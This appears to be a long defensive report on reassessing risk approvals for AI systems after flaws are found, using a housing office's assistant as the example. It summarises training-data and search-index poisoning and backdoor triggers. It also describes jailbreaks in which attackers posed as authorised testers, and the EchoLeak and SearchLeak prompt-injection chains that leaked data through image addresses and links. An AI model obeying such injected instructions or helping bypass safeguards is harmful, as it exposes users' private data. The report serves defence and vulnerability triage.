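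Suppose an attacker used a flaw in a labelling server to redraw the outlines on a few hundred liver scans so that each tumour looked slightly smaller. A model trained on those scans might learn to underestimate tumour size. If the team then used that model to propose outlines for new scans, and busy radiologists accepted most of them, the error would spread into labels the attacker never touched. The team might also have copied the model to a hospital's system months before anyone heard of the flaw, and updating the labelling server would not fix that copy.

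The laboratory therefore has to list every model trained on labels that left the server during the exposure window, and every place where those models or labels went. It can then compare the current labels with a backup from before the server was exposed, ideally one stored on a machine that the server's account could not write to. Most differences will be legitimate corrections, so the laboratory should examine the changes that no annotator remembers making or that were made outside working hours.

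If there is no clean backup, radiologists can redraw a random sample without seeing the stored outlines, but this check can miss tampering when few labels were altered. If an attacker altered 250 of 50,000 labels (0.5%), a sample of 300 has about a 22% chance (0.995^300) of containing none of them. The laboratory would need to sample about 600 labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one altered label, and the radiologist would then have to recognise it as tampering rather than an honest difference of opinion.

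### How little poisoned data it takes

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Risk assessors could once argue that this was unlikely for large language models because their training data is so large. An attacker who needed to control 1% of it would have to plant billions of words.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that argument in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text. The attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish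 whenever the phrase appeared in its input. A hidden response like this is called a backdoor.

A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this gave it no noticeable protection. For that model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data. An assessment that assumed an attacker would need 1% overestimated the required share by a factor of about 6,000.

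Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and it may take more documents to teach a model something complicated, such as writing subtly insecure code. The largest model in the study was also much smaller than today's leading models, so the result may not hold for those. But the researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. That matters more to most deployers, because a supplier often fine-tunes a model on a few thousand of its customers' own documents. An attacker may find it easier to reach those documents than to plant pages all over the web.

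Standard benchmarks may not reveal that a model was trained on poisoned data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. A good score on these benchmarks would therefore not rule out similar poisoning in a hospital's model.

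The housing office's assistant searches tenants' files but doesn't learn from them, and an attacker can poison a search index more easily than a model. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) took a collection of millions of passages and added five false ones for each question they targeted. The system then gave the answer they had chosen about 90% of the time. At the housing office, a forged page among the policy manuals could lead caseworkers to tell tenants that they have 7 days to appeal a decision when they have 28.

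The repair is also easier, because the office can delete the forged page and rebuild the index without changing the model. If the poisoned material went into training, deleting it does not remove what the model learned, so the developer has to go back to a version from before the poisoning or train again on clean data. Further training on good examples can weaken a backdoor, but it is hard to prove that the backdoor is gone when nobody knows the trigger.

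In both cases, fixing the vulnerability that let the material in protects only future data. The office also needs to know when each document arrived, who could have added it and which past answers relied on it. If the assistant's logs record which passages each answer used, the office can find the caseworkers who received the false appeal deadline and contact their tenants. Without those records, it may have to review every letter about appeals sent during the exposure window.

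### Model files that run code

Opening a downloaded model file can be dangerous, even though a model is mostly numbers. Many model files use pickle, a storage format for the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and the program that opens the file carries them out. Whoever made the file can include unrelated instructions, such as copying passwords from the machine.

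Developers have two main defences. One is a different format, such as safetensors, which stores the numbers and a short description of their layout but no instructions. The other is a restricted loading mode in PyTorch, a widely used software package for building and running models. In this mode, PyTorch is supposed to load the numbers without running any instructions in the file.

In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers published an advisory for CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in versions up to 2.5.1 that let a specially made file run code even in restricted mode. If an organisation had followed the standard advice and written "opening a model file cannot run code" in its risk assessment, that statement was wrong. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

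This is the easiest of the weaknesses in models to deal with, because an update makes the assumption true again. To check for earlier harm, the organisation should list the files it opened with the older versions and find out where they came from. A file from a well-known publisher is a small worry if its hash matches the published one, but a file that an employee downloaded from an unknown account to try out is a bigger one. If any file turns out to be malicious, the organisation should treat the machine that opened it as compromised and replace the passwords and keys stored there, because the update does not undo what the file's code has already done.

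This may concern the housing office even though it rents its main model. Search software often uses a second, smaller model to match questions with passages, and the software company may have downloaded that model from a public website. The component inventory should list this smaller model.

A model stored in a safe file format can still be poisoned. Checking that the model does what its supplier describes therefore requires separate evidence from checking that the file cannot run code, and a patch that stops the file from running code does not correct the model's behavior.

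### Bypassing a model's safeguards

AI developers train their models to refuse certain requests. Many also run classifiers, separate models that check requests and replies for signs of misuse. Risk assessors may rely on these safeguards to claim, for example, that the model will not help anyone break into a computer system.

The same request can be legitimate or criminal depending on who is asking. Companies hire people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and those testers ask for the same help as criminals do. The model usually can't check who is asking, so it has to go by what the person writes.

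*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one failure. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The attackers told the model that they worked for a legitimate security company and were running defensive tests. They also split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

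Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated the extent of the operation, banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its detection systems and built better classifiers for this kind of attack.

These measures made the attack harder to repeat but did not make the original claim true. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report in which the security company CrowdStrike described four more groups using Claude and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek between May and August 2026. The groups often got round the safeguards by presenting their work as authorised security testing. Knowledge Hub Media's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find a Zero-Day Exploit* describes a China-linked group that got help from Google's Gemini by posing as an expert. Both accounts are second-hand, but they suggest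 the problem isn't confined to one developer.

Newer models can be harder to fool. The security company Gambit studied a criminal group that attacked online retailers in 2026. According to Reed's summary, the group's main agent used Anthropic's Opus 4.6 after newer models had refused its requests. The newer models' better safeguards apparently worked, but the older model was still available to the group.

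Staying on a named version gives a deployer such as the housing office time to test each change, which is the purpose of the contract terms in the previous section, but it also leaves the old version's weaknesses in place. If a developer announces that a new model resists an attack, the office should ask whether the version it uses does too.

A more accurate assessment would treat a safeguard as lowering the chance of misuse. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^200). In practice the attempts aren't independent, and the developer may ban the account long before the 200th. The calculation is still relevant to AI agents, which can keep trying for 16 hours at little cost. A supplier's figure for blocked attempts is therefore of little use without a limit on how many attempts an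 attacker gets.

If the harm would be serious, the assessment should rely on a control outside the model. The housing office might have assumed that the assistant would refuse to reveal a tenant's medical details to a caseworker who had no good reason to ask, but any caseworker can invent one. The case-management system can block access to the record whatever reason the caseworker gives.

To find out whether a published jailbreak has already been used, it is better to search the logs for replies the model should not have given, such as medical details in answers to caseworkers who weren't assigned to the tenant. Searching for the jailbreak's text will find only people who copied it word for word.

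### Prompt injection and the model's connections

The assistant's integrations determine what an indirect prompt injection like the one in the tenant's letter can achieve. A model that can only summarise the letter might produce a bad summary. If it can also open other tenants' records and send information out of the office, the attacker could steal those records.

The programmer Simon Willison called this combination *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Its three parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information outside. An assistant with all three is open to data theft by anyone who can give it text to read. Removing any one of them blocks the theft but may not prevent other harms, such as injected text making the assistant delete records or give bad advice.

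It can be hard to tell whether a system can send information outside. The housing office would probably think of email but might not think of pictures. When a reply includes a picture stored on another website, the caseworker's browser automatically requests it from that website. The request includes the picture's address, and a manipulated model could put private information in that address. Two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails, meetings and files, worked in roughly this way.

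### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, disclosed the first of them in *Breaking down "EchoLeak"* (2025). An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't have to click anything or even read the email. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the attacker's instructions and put confidential information in the address of an image. The browser then sent the information out.

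Microsoft already had two defences against this general kind of attack. A classifier was meant to detect injected instructions, and Copilot's replies could use only certain outside addresses. The researchers bypassed both. Microsoft catalogued the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, rated it critical and fixed it on its own servers. It said that no customers had been affected.

Customers had assumed, roughly, that an outsider could not use Copilot to read their documents, and this assumption failed. Many customers would never have written it down, because it seemed to follow from outsiders having no accounts. But any outsider could email an employee, and Copilot read the emails with that employee's permissions.

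### SearchLeak

A year later, *SearchLeak* (2026), from the data-security company Varonis, described another way to get the same result. One click on a link could make Copilot search an employee's mailbox, calendar and files and send what it found to an attacker. The link led to a genuine Microsoft website, so tools that block suspicious addresses were unlikely to stop it.

The attack depended on three weaknesses:

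- Copilot treated text contained in the link as instructions.
- Microsoft's safeguard made pictures in a reply harmless only after Copilot had finished writing it, and by then the browser had already requested them.
- The browser's list of approved websites included a Microsoft service that an attacker could use to pass the information on.

Varonis stresses that the attack needed all three. The second and third are familiar faults in web software that programmers know how to fix. The first is a prompt injection, which is harder to eliminate.

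Suppose the original assessment gave each of three safeguards a 10% chance of failing and multiplied these to get a one-in-a-thousand chance that all three fail. The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. Here, researchers looked for a way past each safeguard and combined what they found. An attacker who knew the working combination could have used it repeatedly until Microsoft fixed the flaw. Testing each safeguard separately won't reveal such a combination, so the assessor needs evidence from someone who has attacked all the safeguards together.

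Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), released on 4 June, classifies the flaw as command injection, where a program fails to neutralise special characters in its input. This label may reassure customers too much, because David C's warning about likening prompt injection to SQL injection also applies here.

Varonis describes a demonstration and reports no attacks on customers, but the potential losses were large. Emails often contain security codes and password-reset links, so someone who read them could have broken into other accounts. Copilot could also reach any meeting notes, salary information and plans to buy other companies that the employee who clicked had access to.

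### When the customer has nothing to install

Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its servers in early June, before Varonis published its findings on 15 June, and that administrators did not have to do anything. Microsoft's notice for another 2026 Copilot flaw, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, says the flaw "requires no customer action to resolve".

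That is true of the software, but the customer's own risk assessment still contains a false assumption about what Copilot could leak. The customer can reasonably assume that Microsoft has closed the SearchLeak route, but the claim that Copilot cannot leak its documents is much harder to defend after two successful demonstrations in about a year.

Varonis had also found the same link trick in the consumer version of Copilot, and was surprised that it worked in the business version despite the extra protections. A customer that read about the earlier flaw could have asked Microsoft whether the business version shared it. News about a related product often gives early warning that no vulnerability scanner will report.

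Permissions are the part of the problem that customers can control. Copilot can search whatever the employee can open, and in many organisations that includes old project folders shared with the whole company. Collab365's *SearchLeak pushes Copilot permission cleanup up the list* observes that many small IT teams had planned to tidy these permissions after introducing Copilot. Before Copilot, such a folder might have gone unnoticed for years because nobody searched for it. Copilot can find it in seconds, including when following an attacker's instructions.

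If an employee can open 40,000 files but needs only 2,000, removing the unnecessary access means a successful attack could reach 95% fewer files. This works even against flaws nobody has discovered yet. It doesn't protect the 2,000 files the employee needs, which may be the most sensitive ones.

To look for past attacks, a customer can search its web logs for unusually long links to Copilot's search page, especially ones containing instructions or web code, as Varonis recommends. It can also compare Copilot's record of searches with what employees remember asking. For EchoLeak, it would look for emails containing instructions addressed to an AI assistant. If the customer can't tell when a flaw first appeared, the search should go back to the day Copilot was switched on.

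### Comparing the components

A single attack can involve more than one component. An attacker who took over a labelling server could replace a model file with one that runs code on the next machine to open it, or alter the labels so that the next model learns something false. The person reassessing the risk should therefore start with the flawed component and trace its data, files and permissions into the rest of the system.

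| Component | Broken assumption | Does a patch suffice? | What to check in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline: upload or labelling server | Uploaded files stay where they belong, and only trusted people can reach the server | For new uploads, yes; it does not repair altered data or models | Logs stored on other machines, labels compared with a clean backup, and every model trained on the server's data |
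| Data pipeline: training data or search index | Nobody has planted material, or a small amount would not matter | No; the owner must remove the material, then rebuild the index or retrain the model | When each document arrived, who could add it, and which answers or models used it |
| Model: downloaded file | Opening the file cannot run code | Usually, if no hostile file has already run | Files opened with the faulty version, their sources, and activity on the machines that opened them |
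| Model: learned behaviour | The model refuses harmful requests | Seldom; developers can make a bypass harder | Replies that the model should have refused, and older versions still in use |
| Integration | Outsiders cannot use the model to read or send private data | For the known route only | Web and email logs, the assistant's searches, and everything its account could open |

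## Deciding whether to reassess and how far

Once the housing office knows which component is flawed, it still has to decide how much of its risk assessment to redo. Most security teams start with a score, but the common scores were designed mainly to help decide which flaw to repair first. Whether an earlier approval still holds is a separate question, because even a flaw with a low score can invalidate it.

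### What CVSS, EPSS and SSVC measure

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions about how an attacker would reach the flaw and what the attacker would gain, and a formula turns the answers into a base score. Scores up to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical. The base score does not account for where the affected software is installed, so a flaw gets the same score in a hospital as on a hobbyist's computer. Customers can adjust the score for their own systems, but advisories usually give only the base score.

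The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and updates the estimates daily. The estimates cover attacks anywhere in the world and don't account for how much harm an attack would do. EPSS scores only flaws with CVE numbers, so it can't rate the office's badly configured search index or most jailbreaks.

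Any forecast of this kind can be wrong. Microsoft publishes forecasts with its monthly security updates. *570 Flaws, Three Zero-Days, and the AI That Found Them*, a blog post by the IT services company Thrive, describes a flaw in the July 2026 release that Microsoft had labelled "Exploitation Less Likely". CISA had listed it as exploited weeks before the release.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) gives an action instead of a number. The assessor works through a decision tree, considering whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker can automate the attack, how much control the attacker gains, and whether people could get hurt. For an organisation that installs patches, the answers lead to one of four results: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate. This is closer to what the housing office needs, but the tree determines only how fast to patch and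 doesn't cover whether to reconsider the approval.

### Building one CVSS score

As an example, these are the answers under version 3.1 for the hidden text in a tenant's letter, assuming the upload page has no login.

| Metric | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network: the letter arrives over the internet | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low: the attacker needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
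| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Required: a caseworker has to ask about the case | 0.62 |
| Scope | Unchanged | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality | High: medical details leak | 0.56 |
| Integrity | None | 0 |
| Availability | None | 0 |

The formula has two parts, which the assessor adds together:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0)(1 − 0)] = 3.60
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

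The sum is 6.43. CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 6.5, or Medium.

The value for scope, which records whether an attack crosses from one security authority into another, is debatable. The letter attacks the assistant, but the records sit in the case-management system, which has its own accounts and permissions. If the assessor decides that the attack crosses a boundary, a steeper impact formula applies and the total is multiplied by 1.08, so the score becomes 7.4, or High. Two careful assessors can therefore put the same flaw in different bands, and an office that reassesses only "High" flaws would reassess after one assessor's rating but not after the other's.

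CVSS version 4.0 drops the scope metric and scores damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately. Neither this version nor the previous one has a metric for how often an attack works, which matters for a model whose output varies from one attempt to the next.

### Why attacks on language models score alike

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, examined whether existing vulnerability scoring systems can tell dangerous attacks on language models from minor ones. They chose 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoning. They scored each attack with CVSS, SSVC and two older systems, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. Three language models generated answers, the researchers averaged the answers, and people checked the reasoning.

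Many of the factors hardly varied. The attack vector was "Network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and 53 had a working demonstration but no known use by attackers. In SSVC, all eight attacks that extract data or copy a model were rated "Immediate", the most urgent result. On DREAD's ten-point damage scale, nearly all the attacks scored 7, 8 or 9. In CVSS, only attack complexity separated the attacks reasonably well.

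The researchers blame the design of the systems. Most of the questions concern confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a given type of attack usually affects only one of them. The systems do not account for false information, biased output or lost trust. Many questions allow only two or three answers, so different attacks get the same answer.

The study's method may account for some of the uniformity, because averaging three answers pulls scores towards the middle. The team tested the method on nine ordinary flaws with known scores and judged the match close. The CVSS answers matched exactly for seven of the nine, but the SSVC answers matched in every factor for only one. The totals were also less uniform than the individual factors, with CVSS scores for poisoning attacks ranging from 5.3 to 9.3.

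A more basic problem is that the researchers scored attacks without considering what the attacked system can do. The same jailbreak is trivial against an assistant that can only rewrite sentences but serious against one that can open medical records. A description of the attack doesn't include this difference, so the deployer has to account for it.

### Scoring systems made for AI

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is trying to add the missing context with its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The system is for AI agents, which are models that plan and act through tools. The project released version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

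OWASP starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score and closes part of the gap between that score and 10:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum comes from ten features of the agent, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1:

- acting without human approval
- powerful tools
- control through ordinary language
- use of its surroundings to decide what to do
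- unpredictable output
- reasoning that nobody can trace
- long-term memory
- changing identities
- work with other agents
- ability to modify itself

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated it and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goals over many conversations until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1. The assistant's features add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 and the final score is 7.1, or High. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises limiting the agent's freedom, tools or memory, because a patch alone will do little.

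That advice is more useful than the score, because half a point on one debatable feature moves the flaw into another band. The example gives the assistant a full point for modifying itself because its goals shift. OWASP's scoring guide gives half a point to an agent that can change only its own prompts or settings. Using half a point lowers the score to 6.7, which is Medium.

The formula also compresses scores into a narrow range. OWASP gives ten examples with CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores run only from 7.1 to 10.0 and seven are Critical, which is little help to a team that already has too many urgent flaws. If an assessor calls the safeguards strong, a mitigation factor of 0.67 then caps every score at 6.7. When a finding shows that a safeguard doesn't work, the assessor should use a factor of 1 until someone has tested the repair. OWASP describes the 0.67 factor as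 provisional and is also drafting an SSVC-style decision tree to use alongside the scores.

Microsoft takes a simpler approach for its own products. In August 2023, it added AI flaws to its severity classification (Microsoft, 2023). In the current version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or act on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. If the user has to click, the rating drops one level to Important. By that standard, EchoLeak is Critical and SearchLeak is Important, although a customer could lose the same emails to either.

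Microsoft doesn't give harmful or false content a severity rating. It decides only whether a report of such content is in scope for investigation. A supplier following this approach could leave a flaw unrated if it makes an assistant give tenants the wrong appeal deadline, even if a tenant loses their home as a result.

If a flaw in Windows combines with behaviour that the designers intended and the result is worse, Microsoft's classification rates the flaw by the worse result. AI deployers could borrow this rule. Language models are intended to follow instructions, so an assessor should score a flaw together with whatever the model could be told to do next.

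### When a language model assigns the score

Reports of flaws arrive faster than people can score them, and companies increasingly consider using language models to do it. In *Narratives Mislead*, a study from October, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested how well models score these reports. They collected 4,281 public reports from two bug-bounty platforms, Huntr and HackerOne. They then selected 240 Huntr reports for which the company and the researcher had agreed on every CVSS answer, and asked eight models to score them using up to four styles of prompt.

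At best, the models put 49.58% of reports in the right severity band. Answering "Medium" every time would have been right for 39.17%. Further training raised one small model's accuracy to 56.25%, but the team chose the training settings using the same 240 reports, so that figure is probably too high.

The models mostly erred by overestimating severity. Every combination of model and prompt overestimated at least 45% of the reports, and the worst overestimated 91%. No model given a worked example recognised more than one of the 25 Low-severity reports. Feng and colleagues point out that a high score needs only one plausible route to serious harm, while a low score needs evidence that no such route exists, which reports seldom contain.

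They traced the errors to three confusions:

- Models treated possible harm as harm that someone had shown. One report described a way to overwrite files and mentioned that an attacker could go on to plant a malicious program. The agreed answer for confidentiality was "None", but every model that gave a usable answer chose "High".
- Models took severe damage as proof that an attack crossed a security boundary, and so got scope wrong.
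- Models filled in missing information with the worst case.

Some mistakes were arithmetic errors. Two models gave answers that produce a score of 10.0 but reported 9.8. The study therefore recommends that the model only answer the questions and that ordinary software calculate the score. It also recommends separating what a reporter demonstrated from what they claim, and sending a report to a person when a High or Critical rating depends on speculation or missing facts.

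The accuracy figures are out of date because the eight models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are well behind current ones. In a small test on four reports, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 got the arithmetic right, but it inferred an account takeover that one reporter had never claimed and scored that flaw 6.1. When the researchers gave it the same report with claims and evidence in separate fields, it scored the flaw 4.2. Human scorers are inconsistent too. The two published scores differed for three of the four reports, and for this flaw they were 8.1 and 3.5.

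A risk assessment has to cover what an attacker might do next, but a CVSS score should not include that speculation. The housing office should therefore record a score based on what the reporter showed and list the possible further consequences separately.

### Four levels of response

None of these scores shows whether the office's approval relied on something false. The office has to check that by comparing the finding with its own assessment, and then choose one of four responses.

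| Response | What the office does | What happens to the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and log | Installs the fix, searches the logs for the exposure window and records the episode | It stands |
| Targeted reassessment | Redoes the claims that relied on the false assumption | It stands, with changes to the affected part |
| Full reassessment | Redoes the whole risk and impact assessment | A named person decides again whether to accept the residual risk |
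| Suspension | Switches off the affected function, or the whole system if it can't separate the two | It is on hold |

An office can suspend a system during either kind of reassessment to protect people while it works out the answer, but suspending the system and doing nothing else only postpones the decision.

### A rule for choosing the response

The four-question rule below is this report's own synthesis. It does not come from a standards body, and nobody has tested it on a collection of real cases.

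1. Can anyone reach the flaw in this configuration? If a setting blocks it and the office has tested that setting, patch and log. If nobody knows, assume that the answer is yes.
2. Does the flaw break an assumption in the written assessment? If it doesn't, and no claim relied on it silently, patch and log.
3. Could the office undo the harm? It can correct a wrong address in a draft, but it can't make someone forget a neighbour's diagnosis.
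4. Does the fix make the assumption true again?

If the flaw is reachable and breaks an assumption, the last two answers determine the response.

| | The fix restores the assumption | The fix doesn't restore it |
|---|---|---|
| The office can undo the harm | Patch and log | Targeted reassessment |
| The office can't undo the harm | Patch and log if complete logs show no attack; otherwise targeted reassessment | Full reassessment |

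The office should also suspend the affected function if the harm would be permanent, the flaw has not been fixed and no interim control blocks it. Permanently removing a function counts as a fix that restores the assumption.

Three flaws in the housing assistant show how far the response can depart from the score.

A flaw in the file converter on the overnight server lets an attacker run commands by uploading a disguised image. Its CVSS score is 9.8 out of 10. Tenant uploads can reach the flaw, it breaks the assumption that uploaded files cannot run code, and nobody could undo the theft of the tenants' records. But the new version of the converter fixes the flaw completely. If logs stored on another machine cover the whole exposure window and show no attack, the office can patch and log.

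Another flaw lets text in an uploaded letter change the flat number in the emails that the assistant drafts to the repairs contractor. Its score is 4.3, or Medium. The original assessment assumed that drafts contain the correct address, and no patch will reliably stop a model from following text in a document. The worst likely result is that a plumber goes to the wrong flat and the office has to book another visit. The flaw needs a targeted reassessment of the email integration, which may end with a rule that the address must come from the tenant's record, not the model.

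Suppose the office also uses the assistant to sort repair requests by urgency. A tester finds that a contractor can hide a sentence in an inspection report that makes the assistant mark a dangerous boiler as routine. The attacker needs a contractor's account, a caseworker has to open the list, and the only effect on the software is one altered label. That gives a CVSS score of 3.5, or Low. But carbon monoxide might poison a family waiting for the repair. The supplier can filter out the sentence the tester used, but not every rewording of it. The office has to suspend the urgency ratings and have staff sort requests by hand. It also has to redo the full assessment, because it judged who could be hurt on the assumption that the ratings reflected the facts.

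These examples were chosen because the severity of the flaw doesn't match the need to reassess, and many flaws with high scores do deserve a full reassessment. But an office that reassessed only flaws scoring 7.0 or more would have reassessed the converter but not the boiler.

The rule could reward a vague assessment, because an office that wrote down only three assumptions has only three that can be shown to be false. The second question therefore also covers claims that relied on unstated assumptions. Answering it honestly requires someone willing to say that the original assessment left something out.

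### Events, thresholds and dates

The office also needs to decide in advance what will trigger these questions. A trigger can be an event, a number that crosses a threshold or a scheduled date.

| Type | Example | What it misses | When it wastes effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A finding breaks a written assumption | Flaws nobody has reported, and small problems that add up | When people report many trivial findings |
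| Threshold | A CVSS score reaches 7.0 | Low-scoring flaws with serious effects | When scorers exaggerate |
| Calendar | A review every January | Anything urgent between reviews | When nothing has changed |

The main drawback of relying on scheduled reviews is delay. If the office reviews its assessment once a year and findings arrive at random, a finding waits six months on average. But a scheduled review can catch problems that no single event would reveal. Suppose the office has accepted ten flaws, each with a 2% chance of causing an incident in a year. None looks worrying alone, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one incident in a year is 18% (1 − 0.98^10).

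Lists of known problems also go out of date. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven new categories after a year of testing deployed agents. The previous list would not have prompted even a careful assessor to consider them.

OWASP recommends reassessing after material changes to the system, after significant changes in the threats, and on a schedule, such as every quarter or year. The European code for developers of the most capable models sets its own triggers. A flaw present since launch in an unchanged system fits OWASP's list only loosely, as a newly observed attack technique. A deployer should therefore also explicitly require reassessment when a written assumption is found to be false.

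Thresholds work better for deciding which findings to review first than for deciding whether to review them at all. A slightly wrong score does little harm if it only changes a finding's place in the queue, but if it determines whether anyone reviews the finding, the same error can mean that nobody ever does.

### How many findings AI produced in 2026

An organization that uses individual findings to trigger reassessment now has far more of them to consider than it did a year or two ago. The CVE list has gained about twice as many entries in 2026 as in 2025, although attackers exploit only a small share of the listed vulnerabilities.

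Software companies' own figures show part of the reason. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system of more than 100 AI agents that find possible flaws, debate them and prove which ones an attacker could exploit. The system found all 21 flaws Microsoft had planted in a private test program, with no false alarms. In one Windows component, it found 96% of the flaws Microsoft had confirmed over the previous five years. Expert Insights' *Microsoft’s New AI Bug Hunter Finds 16 Windows Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the system also found 16 of the flaws Microsoft fixed in its May 2026 update.

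In *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), about the same update, Microsoft told customers to expect larger releases for some time. The company had not changed its standard for deciding which flaws need a fix, so that doesn't explain the growth. Thrive put the July release at 570 flaws.

More people are also reporting flaws. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft paid 562 outside researchers, up from 344 the year before, for 2,531 eligible reports (eSecurity Planet, *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*, 2026). Part of the increase came from Microsoft accepting reports about more kinds of software.

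Customers can have fewer decisions to make than there are findings. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox using Anthropic's Mythos model, but only three warranted CVE numbers, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*. Someone who installs the updated browser gets the fixes without studying each flaw. Microsoft advises customers to sort findings by exposure and impact rather than by number.

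### What happens to the queue

Suppose a city's security team looks after several AI systems and receives 40 findings a week. A proper review takes six hours, and the team has 90 reviewer hours a week, so it can review 15 findings and must leave 25. After 13 weeks, 325 are waiting, and clearing them would take nearly 22 weeks even if no more arrived. If the team reviews the oldest findings first, a flaw reported at the end of the quarter waits nearly 22 weeks for review, and if it hasn't been fixed, those weeks add to its exposure window.

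Now suppose the team quickly checks all 40 findings for reachability and broken assumptions, and sends only 12 to a full review. Those reviews take 72 hours, or 80% of capacity. The remaining 18 hours allow at most 27 minutes to check each finding. At ten minutes each, the checks take just under seven hours and leave about 11 for emergencies.

Teams need spare time because findings don't arrive evenly. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average number of jobs waiting or in progress is u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. At 80% the average is four jobs, and at 95% it is 19. A real team won't match the model exactly, but one that plans to use every hour will have no time to catch up after a bad week.

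Each week, 28 findings get only a quick look, which adds up to 364 a quarter. If the sorting is wrong about 2% of them, seven flaws that needed a review won't get one. The team can check for this by using one of its 12 weekly reviews on a finding chosen at random from the rejected pile. After 13 checks without a mistake, the error rate could still be as high as one in five, at 95% confidence. After a year of checks without a mistake, that upper limit falls to about 6%.

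### Reviewing classes of flaw together

The team could also review similar findings together. If ten reports in a month all show that text in a document can steer the assistant, reviewing each one separately would repeat most of the work. Microsoft reports that most of the additional flaws AI finds in code it has already studied belong to well-understood categories, which makes grouping more practical.

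Grouping can also lead to a better decision. If an office treats each successful prompt injection as a separate fault, it may keep adding filters and leave its approval in place. Looking at all ten together makes it more likely to admit that uploaded files can steer the model, and to redesign what the assistant can open. Once the assessment assumes that files can steer the model, the next prompt injection doesn't contradict it. Provided the limits on access still hold, the office can patch and log the injection without reassessing, so one full reassessment can replace dozens of smaller ones.

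If a team judges a group of findings by its typical member, it will miss one that is unusually serious. For example, thirty flaws in a file converter may only make it crash, while another with a similar description lets an attacker run commands. A mistake about the group also affects the assessment of every finding in it.

Combinations of weaknesses are even harder to assess. SearchLeak needed three weaknesses of different kinds, and a team that groups findings only by technical type is more likely to consider such weaknesses separately and call each one minor.

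On balance, it makes sense to group findings for the reassessment but not for the initial check. The team should still check each finding individually to see whether an attacker can reach it and whether the harm would be permanent. It can then group the findings by the assumption they break, so that the same reviewer sees, for example, three different weaknesses that all threaten the assumption that outsiders cannot read tenants' records. Any finding that attackers are already exploiting should get its own review.

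## Redoing the risk and impact assessment

A targeted reassessment covers fewer claims than a full one, but the steps are the same. The office:

1. finds every claim that relied on the broken assumption;
2. estimates the likelihood of harm again;
3. estimates the severity again and works out who would suffer;
4. examines the exposure window;
5. compares the risk with the limit it set before launch;
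6. records who accepts or refuses the residual risk.

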